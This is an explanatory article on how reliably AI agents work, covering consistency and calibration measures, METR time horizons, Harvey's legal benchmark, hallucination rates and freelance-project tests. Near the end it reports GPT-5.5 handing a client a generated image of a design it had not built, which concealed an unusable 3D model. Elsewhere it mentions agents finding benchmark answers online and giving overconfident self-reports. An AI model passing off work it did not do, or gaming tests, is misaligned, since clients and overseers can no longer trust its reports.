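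Some failures recur every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, running each task three times. On one class of decision, 11 of the 13 never got a task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. The researchers conclude that poor performance on these decisions persists when agents try again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. Employers could sort tasks the same way, because a trial is misleading only for tasks the agent sometimes solves.

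### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure agents' reliability. They drew on how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge a system to define twelve measures across four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on the same task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
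| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change a little? | Faulty tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance; severity of harm |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, files or calculation. The other was τ-bench (tau-bench), in which the agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the booking database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The faulty tasks would have distorted the results on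 confidence as well as accuracy, because an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Each agent did every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reran the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools made to fail.

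The formula for outcome consistency is short. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a task, then

outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent passes it all five times or fails it all five times. Four passes in five give *p* = 0.8 and a score of 0.36, and three passes give 0.04. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks would score 1. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would average about 0.2 rather than 0, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result.

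An agent that fails every time gets full marks for outcome consistency, so the score means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency but succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and succeeded on 71.1%.

The February 2026 draft of the study, which AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* announced, covered 14 models and used a faulty version of this formula. It gave zero to every task on which the five results were not identical, so four passes in five scored the same as three. Consistency figures quoted from the draft are too low. Readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it. The researchers also closed several routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including websites that host copies of them.

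### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on airline service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison somewhat overstates how much more the agents differ in accuracy than in reliability. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and even the weakest agents scored at least 0.84 on robustness, so a third of the score had little room to rise. Weak agents also get credit for failing consistently. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the average.

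Outcome consistency is the most worrying of them. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, scored 0.85. An agent would get about that score if nearly a quarter of its tasks came out one way four times in five and the rest never varied. For an airline, each of those varying tasks could be a refund request that the agent approves for one customer and refuses for another in identical circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task and so vary more from run to run.

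How consistently an agent performs depends heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. An airline agent chooses from a limited set of actions, whereas one doing research on the open web can take many different approaches. If that explains the difference, firms should expect steadier results from processing refunds than from researching a market. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, which makes it harder to budget for an agent even when it gets the right answer.

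Agents became much better at following rules. The share of tasks with no violation ranged from 67% for the worst agent to 99% for the best, and the newest models generally scored highest. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of the work agents do, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. They ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another scaffold might have produced different results. A language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Choosing the measures and how to combine them was partly a matter of opinion. Turning off randomness may have made agents look more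 consistent than they would be in settings chosen for accuracy. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the results don't apply directly to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether enough capability would settle it

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy unless agents are perfectly accurate. An agent that is always right is also always consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence. But the agents they tested were far from perfect, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, consistent failures will remain easier to handle than random ones, because developers can find their cause and users can work around them.

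*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when accuracy is close to perfect. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, wording or layout.

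The researchers ran each question six times and calculated pass^4, the chance that a model answers correctly on all of four tries. If a model answered correctly in five of the six runs, only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the wrong answer. Its pass^4 on that question is therefore 33%, although its success rate on a single try is 83%. The strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in a row.

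| Model | One try | All four tries at a question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score. Small differences in accuracy also grow with repeated tries. Opus 5.5 is less than seven percentage points behind Astra on one try and 29 points behind over 16 tries, though refusals by Anthropic's safety filters account for about four of those points.

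Some of the drop from 97% to 86% occurs because a longer run of attempts offers more chances to fail. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, only about 60% of families would pass. The models did better than that because many of their errors fell on the same questions each time. Nearly all of Astra's errors did, which is why its score hardly changes between one try and four.

So the objection is partly right. On these easy questions, the best model has almost stopped varying from run to run, but it still reliably gets a small set of them wrong. Most models have not reached that point. Across all 18, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always failed and half to questions that it sometimes failed. Even a consistent failure can surprise a user, because a model that failed one question in a family usually answered the other three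 correctly on all six runs. A firm that tested one version of a form might never see the error that a slightly different layout would cause.

Different models often failed the same question, too. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, got the same version wrong. This is some of the best evidence that a firm can't rely on a competitor's model to catch its own model's errors.

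About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, mostly from misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. These count as source errors because the model made a false statement about a picture it was given. More time to reason did little to prevent them. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions. These results are therefore less of a concern for an employer whose agents read plain text than for one whose agents read scanned forms and charts.

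Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they allowed no tools, so the 86% is not an estimate of how models perform on ordinary work. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, which is below the best models' scores, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times in a row.

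### Confidence that shows when an agent will fail

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks correctly but gives no useful sign of which ones it got wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, it releases 100 failures. Another agent is right only 80% of the time, but it passes 250 tasks to a person, including 190 of its 200 failures. Of the 750 it releases, ten are wrong. The second agent makes twice as many mistakes as the first but releases a tenth as many, though a person has to handle 250 of the tasks.

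For unsupervised work, then, a good signal of likely failure can be more useful than a lower error rate. This favours the standard that lets a model state falsehoods as long as the system flags them. Pan and colleagues make the related demand that repeated runs should not contradict one another when a system reports certainty.

No agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested had a signal nearly as good as the one in the example. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with access to the full record of its work. They chose this method because it is the only one ordinary customers can use, since they can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity.

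The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success. The best agent scored 0.93, so its confidence was off by about seven percentage points on average. The worst scored 0.36. Scores have improved in recent models.

The discrimination score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means the success always had the higher confidence, and random ratings would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The second agent in the example would need a score of about 0.94.

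The most accurate agent had one of the two lowest scores, 0.54, which is only a little better than random confidence ratings would get. Suppose a firm used this agent for 100 tasks, 20 of which it would get wrong, and had staff review the 50 with the lowest confidence ratings. If the ratings were random, staff would review about ten of the failures and the other ten would go out unreviewed, so the error rate in the unreviewed work would still be about 20%.

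An agent can have this weakness and still get a high Brier score, which the researchers use as their overall measure of predictability. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The most accurate agent scored 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence after every task, even though a constant rating can't distinguish failures from successes. Anyone choosing an agent to work unsupervised should ask for the discrimination score separately.

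The airline tasks are the closest of these tests to real unsupervised service, and the results are poor. Discrimination has generally improved on these tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues' charts show that every agent was severely overconfident. For most agents, withholding the work they were least confident in would have improved accuracy no more than withholding work at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence ratings were of some use, and Opus 4.7 was underconfident.

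*Humanity's First Exam* provides some evidence on newer models, although it did not collect confidence ratings. Another model, acting as a judge, found expressions of doubt in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. A second judge put Anthropic's figure at 26% but ranked the three companies in the same order. Most wrong answers therefore came without a warning. The researchers did not check how often the models expressed doubt about right answers, so Anthropic's higher figure may reflect a generally cautious style rather than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

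A firm can repeat an agent's task and withhold results that disagree, rather than rely on the agent's report about itself. This can help with agents as well as with factual questions. If the agent issues refunds, the trial runs would have to take place on a copy of the booking system, because repeated runs on the live system might refund the customer more than once. Repetition misses failures that recur on every run, and these may make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve.

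## How small errors add up over long tasks

An agent that closes a company's accounts may take hundreds of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and success at one step has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p* to the power *n*:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
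| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each of Karpathy's nines therefore lets an agent take about ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. The same arithmetic applies to false statements. GPT-5.2 got about 0.8% of its claims wrong in OpenAI's tests. At that rate, a memo with 100 claims has a 45% chance of containing no false ones.

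### The half-life of an agent

Few tasks come divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measured tasks by how long they take a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, and then gives the same tasks to agents (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

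Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the longest task the agent completes with probability *p* is

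T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly a half. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes 24-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less.

This fitted the data of early 2025 fairly well. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio was a quarter instead of the predicted third, but the difference was within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

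He has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded in February 2026 by an analysis from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, *k*:

success on a task of length t = 0.5 to the power (t/T)^k

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and Ord puts most of them near 0.6. With that value, an agent has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 25% the half-life model predicts. But it does worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than that horizon, so the tasks it can complete with 99% reliability are also shorter than predicted.

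A curve like this can fall even if agents don't get steadier as they work. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half its tasks and a 10% chance for the rest. It will complete 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour ones. The half-life model predicts only 25% for the two-hour tasks, and the agent exceeds that even though its hazard is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that mixing tasks with different constant hazards can produce any of Hamilton's curves with *k* below 1.

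METR's data suggest that a model's success rate at a given task length reflects, in good part, a mix of tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How long the wait for 99% might be

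METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the data Ord first used, it doubled every seven months.

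METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. The table assumes they will. For a model with a 24-hour horizon at 50%, it shows the horizons at higher success rates and how long each would take to reach 24 hours.

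| Success required | Horizon with constant hazard | Wait | Horizon with k = 0.6 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 6 months | 3.6 hours | 10 months |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 10 months | 1 hour | 16 months |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 22 months | 75 seconds | 37 months |

Under each model, the wait between 50% and 99% reliability is the same for tasks of any length. If agents can now complete a week's work with 50% reliability, they would reach 99% by about September 2028 under the half-life model and by the end of 2029 under the other model. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, even the shorter wait would be more than three and a half years. The 99% horizon would never catch up with the 50% horizon, since both would keep growing.

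The 99% row is little better than a guess. Zhao cites a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for Hamilton's estimates of *k* for leading models, and using 0.9 instead of 0.6 raises the 99% horizon from 75 seconds to 13 minutes. METR uses a different type of curve, which Ord says fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability, but he concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

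Even the 80% horizon is hard to estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. That is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, while the half-life model predicts a third. The ratio is lower partly because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours.

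METR mentions research suggesting that people, too, get trivial tasks wrong once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If that is right, few people would have a long 99% horizon, and a firm that demands one from an agent is holding it to a higher standard than its staff meet.

Estimates of time horizons are rough, though the trend is steadier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR (2026) used for that estimate were eight hours or longer. The newer suite has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

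Each tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, may not represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

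METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs, which is a more serious problem for employers. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation for its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the models' designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

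OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for work that its own researchers delegate to AI agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The investor and writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real work, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Faisal gives Naam's results as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 41 times as long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

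These figures allow a rough check on the two models. If the typical OpenAI task takes three hours, a 46% success rate implies an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes with a constant hazard and about 22 minutes with *k* at 0.6. The 22-minute result is much closer to Naam's figure of 16 minutes. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured horizon. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Still, an employer planning from METR's headline figure could greatly overestimate how long an agent can safely work alone.

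### Sixty requirements in one piece of legal work

The half-life model assumes that the parts of a task fail independently. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark can test that assumption because its graders mark each requirement separately. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks modelled on how a law-firm partner delegates to an associate. The agent must produce a finished piece of work from an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant.

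One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. The agent must review eight important contracts and other papers, find the provisions that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The designers planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria to cover them. One criterion is whether the memo points out that a licence stops being exclusive after the takeover. Others require the total financial exposure or a timeline of the consents needed.

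The agent passes only if its work meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because the missing issue could change the economics of the deal. That is fair for work that goes out unreviewed, but harsh for a draft, since a partner might add the missing point in five minutes and some criteria cover formatting. LawNext, a legal news site, cautions that Harvey sells AI to law firms and has decided, with its research partners, what counts as good legal work.

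The public set had 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task, when it launched in May 2026. It has since grown to 1,749 tasks. The best agent on Mercor's *Harvey LAB* board passes 27.4% of them on a single attempt.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports the criterion pass rate and the task pass rate for 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. The table gives some of its results from 19 November. The third column shows the task pass rate expected if each task had 60 criteria and failures were independent.

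| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed if failures were independent | Tasks actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |

Every model passed far more tasks than it would have if failures were independent, so the failures must cluster. Argon missed an average of about two criteria per task, but it passed 27% of the tasks outright, so it missed an average of about three in the tasks it failed. The benchmark's design explains some of this clustering. Each planted issue in the Crestview task has between four and nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action, so an agent that overlooks the issue can fail all of them. Tasks also differ in difficulty and probably in their number of criteria, and either difference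 would raise the share of tasks passed outright.

Because failures cluster, agents pass more long tasks than pⁿ predicts, but a law firm still couldn't release the results unread. If failures were independent, an agent would have to meet 99.8% of the criteria to pass 90% of tasks. Argon fails 3.7% of the criteria, so it would need to cut its failures to about a twentieth of the current rate. If its failures kept clustering as they do now, cutting them to about a twelfth would be enough.

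Grading errors compound just as an agent's errors do. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect agent would pass only about 55% of the tasks. Argon's score of 27% would then correspond to a true pass rate of about 50%. Grading errors in the agent's favour would instead raise its score.

Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges and averages the task pass rates from the two. In the current version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have satisfied. If each had been in a different task, a perfect agent would have scored at most 86%. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had hidden tracked changes from the judges, so they couldn't see which text an agent had inserted or deleted.

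The ranking is another reason to read the scores cautiously. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, passed only 5.0% of tasks. It may be weak at legal work, or it may write in a way that these criteria penalise. The leaderboard has no score for human associates, so we can't tell how far a 27% pass rate falls short of what a firm already accepts from them.

### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

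These calculations assume that every mistake is final, but people who expect agents to manage long tasks can reply that agents notice and correct many of their mistakes. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors before they do any harm. Its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%, even though it makes mistakes as often as before.

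Agents probably correct many of their own mistakes already. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. If such a task took 500 actions and the agent couldn't correct any mistakes, it would need to get about 99.86% of its actions right to succeed half the time. Given how often today's models get factual questions wrong, they seem unlikely to be that accurate.

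Errors are unusually easy to repair in debugging, however, because the agent can see when a program crashes or gives the wrong output. An invented contract term in a legal memo produces no such signal, so the agent may repeat it in its risk assessment and base a recommendation on it. Hallucination may therefore do more harm in long tasks than its share of all errors suggests, because it is one of the kinds of error an agent is least likely to notice by itself.

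People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, as Ord suggested. In METR's original data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25%.) Hamilton's estimate of *k* for people, about 0.37, is also well below the values for agents. But the human figures combine people of different ability, and a mixture of strong and weak performers can produce the same pattern even if none of them corrects any mistakes.

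Errors can also spread, as they did in the accounting test that Marcus cites. If a model enters the wrong closing balance for February, every later balance will be wrong even if all its later sums are right. These further errors don't lower the score on an all-or-nothing test, since the first unrepaired error has already failed the task, but they matter a great deal to whoever has to correct the books in December.

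Agents may also make more new errors as a task goes on. METR's horizons can't show whether this happens because, as Zhao shows, the same curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. He also describes a recent analysis that found hazards rising within tasks, after using METR's repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty between tasks. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

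Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. He gave each model a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps, then compared its accuracy on the steps the two versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those first steps when the task was longer. Longer lists of data in the prompt caused the largest part of the loss, about half of it on one model. Accuracy also fell when the steps were independent calculations. Zhao cites Li and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that combining independent subtasks made models less accurate on each.

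These experiments suggest that the *p* in pⁿ gets smaller as *n* gets larger, but they used an artificial task, and they don't show that one error leads to another, since the first steps come before most of the errors could happen. If *p* also gets smaller in real work, estimates of an agent's success on a long project based on its record on short assignments will be too high, even after allowing for the number of steps.

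A firm can limit both problems by dividing the work into stages and checking each one before the next begins. If it split a 24-hour task into eight three-hour stages, an agent with a 24-hour horizon at 50% would complete each stage 92% of the time with a constant hazard, or 82% of the time with *k* at 0.6. If the agent could repeat the stages it failed, it would finish the whole task after an average of nine or ten attempts in total, instead of failing half the time. The agent would have to be capable of sometimes completing each stage, and the firm would have to check every attempt well enough to catch errors the agent has missed.

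## How much professional work fails because of hallucination

A legal memo that misquotes a contract may also overlook a risk and ignore an instruction. If so, the firm couldn't send it out even after correcting the quotation. Suppose a firm rejects 100 memos, of which 40 contain a false statement, and 30 of those 40 also have another serious fault. Hallucination is present in 40% of the rejected memos, but eliminating it would make only 10% of them usable. Anyone deciding whether a model that never hallucinated could work without review needs to know the second figure.

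The best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the version of Harvey's legal benchmark in which a piece of work gets no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The check also records minor hallucinations, which are real errors but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, and these don't reduce the score. Three models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade the work against the criteria. The score is the share of the three that pass the work on every criterion, averaged over the tasks.

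The leaderboard doesn't show how many pieces of work met every criterion but failed the hallucination check, but its other figures allow an estimate. If a model makes an average of *h* material hallucinations per task, and they are spread randomly across tasks, a share e^(−h) of its work will contain none. Dividing the model's score by that share estimates what it would have scored without the check. The last column below shows these estimates.

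| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score | Estimated score without hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 24% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% | 20% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | 15% |

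For GPT-6.2 Astra, the conclusion hardly depends on the estimate. Astra averages 0.06 material hallucinations per task, so at most about six in 100 pieces of work contain one. It fails 85 in 100, so at least 79 fail for reasons other than hallucination. Even if removing the hallucinations made the other six meet every criterion, Astra's score would rise only from 15% to 21%.

OpenAI's recent progress on this benchmark also did not come from fewer hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 8.6% with 0.03 material hallucinations per task. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% with twice as many.

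Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, by contrast, met more criteria than any other model in the top 15 but scored less than half as high as Astra for Law, probably because it made more than 50 times as many material hallucinations. The estimate of 48% is probably too high, because models tend to hallucinate on tasks they would fail anyway. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in Vals AI's version of the benchmark and passed 27% of the tasks. If Muse Spark would pass about the same share without the hallucination check, then the check caused it to fail two-thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have passed.

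So the importance of hallucination depends on the model as well as the profession. Eliminating it would help a law firm using Muse Spark a great deal, but would help one using GPT-6.2 Astra very little. Even then, by these estimates, both firms would still have to reject at least half of the work.

### What lawyers mind most

Artificial Analysis added the check because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found hallucinations to be a primary factor in which outputs lawyers prefer, though it gives no figure for this. Hallucination causes few of Astra's failures, but even a rare defect can determine which output a lawyer prefers when it occurs. An invented contract term is harder to deal with than a missing timeline, which a partner reading the memo can simply ask for. The partner has to wonder what else in the memo is invented, and may have to reread all the contracts to find out.

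The share of failures due to hallucination also depends on how strict the standard is. Work fails this benchmark if it misses even one of about 60 criteria. If a firm accepted three or four missing points but no material falsehoods, much of Astra's failed work would become usable, but most of Muse Spark's would not. Hallucination would then cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

Most failures in legal drafting have causes other than hallucination, so eliminating hallucination would not be enough to automate the work. It may still be necessary, because Muse Spark's results suggest that a model can become very good at everything else and still be held back by false statements.

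The check could make hallucination look rarer than it is because it compares the work only with the documents supplied for the task. It is well suited to catching a misquoted contract but might miss a misstatement of a statute that isn't in those documents. It is less of a concern that wrong answers could be counted only as omissions. If a memo gives the wrong total for the client's financial exposure, it fails the criterion, but the check should also flag the error.

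Comparing scores from before and after the hallucination check was introduced does not isolate its effect, because the tasks, criteria and judges changed at the same time. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 14.2% in July, for Claude Fable 5, without the check. Fable 5.2 now scores half that with it. Even without the check, 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks in July, so hallucination cannot have been the only reason they failed.

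### Legal research in 2024

Two years earlier, hallucination accounted for a much larger share of failures in legal research. Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three commercial legal tools and to GPT-4, which answered from memory. Some were ordinary research questions, and others depended on the date or jurisdiction, contained a false premise or asked for a simple fact. The researchers put each answer into only one category, so each type of failure's share of the total can be calculated directly from their results.

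Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%, so hallucination made up roughly half of its failures. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%, which is more than half of its failures. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so only about a fifth of its failures were hallucinations. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the commercial tools.

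The fall in hallucination's share of failures, from about half in 2024 to a few per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, is partly real and partly due to the change of task. A research question usually has one answer, while a memo with 60 requirements gives a tool far more chances to leave something out. A firm that uses AI only to answer research questions should therefore expect hallucination to cause a larger share of its failures than the Harvey results suggest.

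### Freelance projects that clients would refuse

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark was released in October 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, or from six of the 240 projects to 38. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the new rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

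The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The work that human evaluators rejected had therefore often already passed one review.

The Center's examples suggest why they rejected it. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

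GPT-5.5's picture is close to a hallucination, because it shows a design that GPT-5.5 had not produced. The false picture also hid another failure, which was that GPT-5.5's actual 3D model was unusable. If GPT-5.5 had supplied a picture of that 3D model instead, the client would have seen the problem at once, but the project would still have failed.

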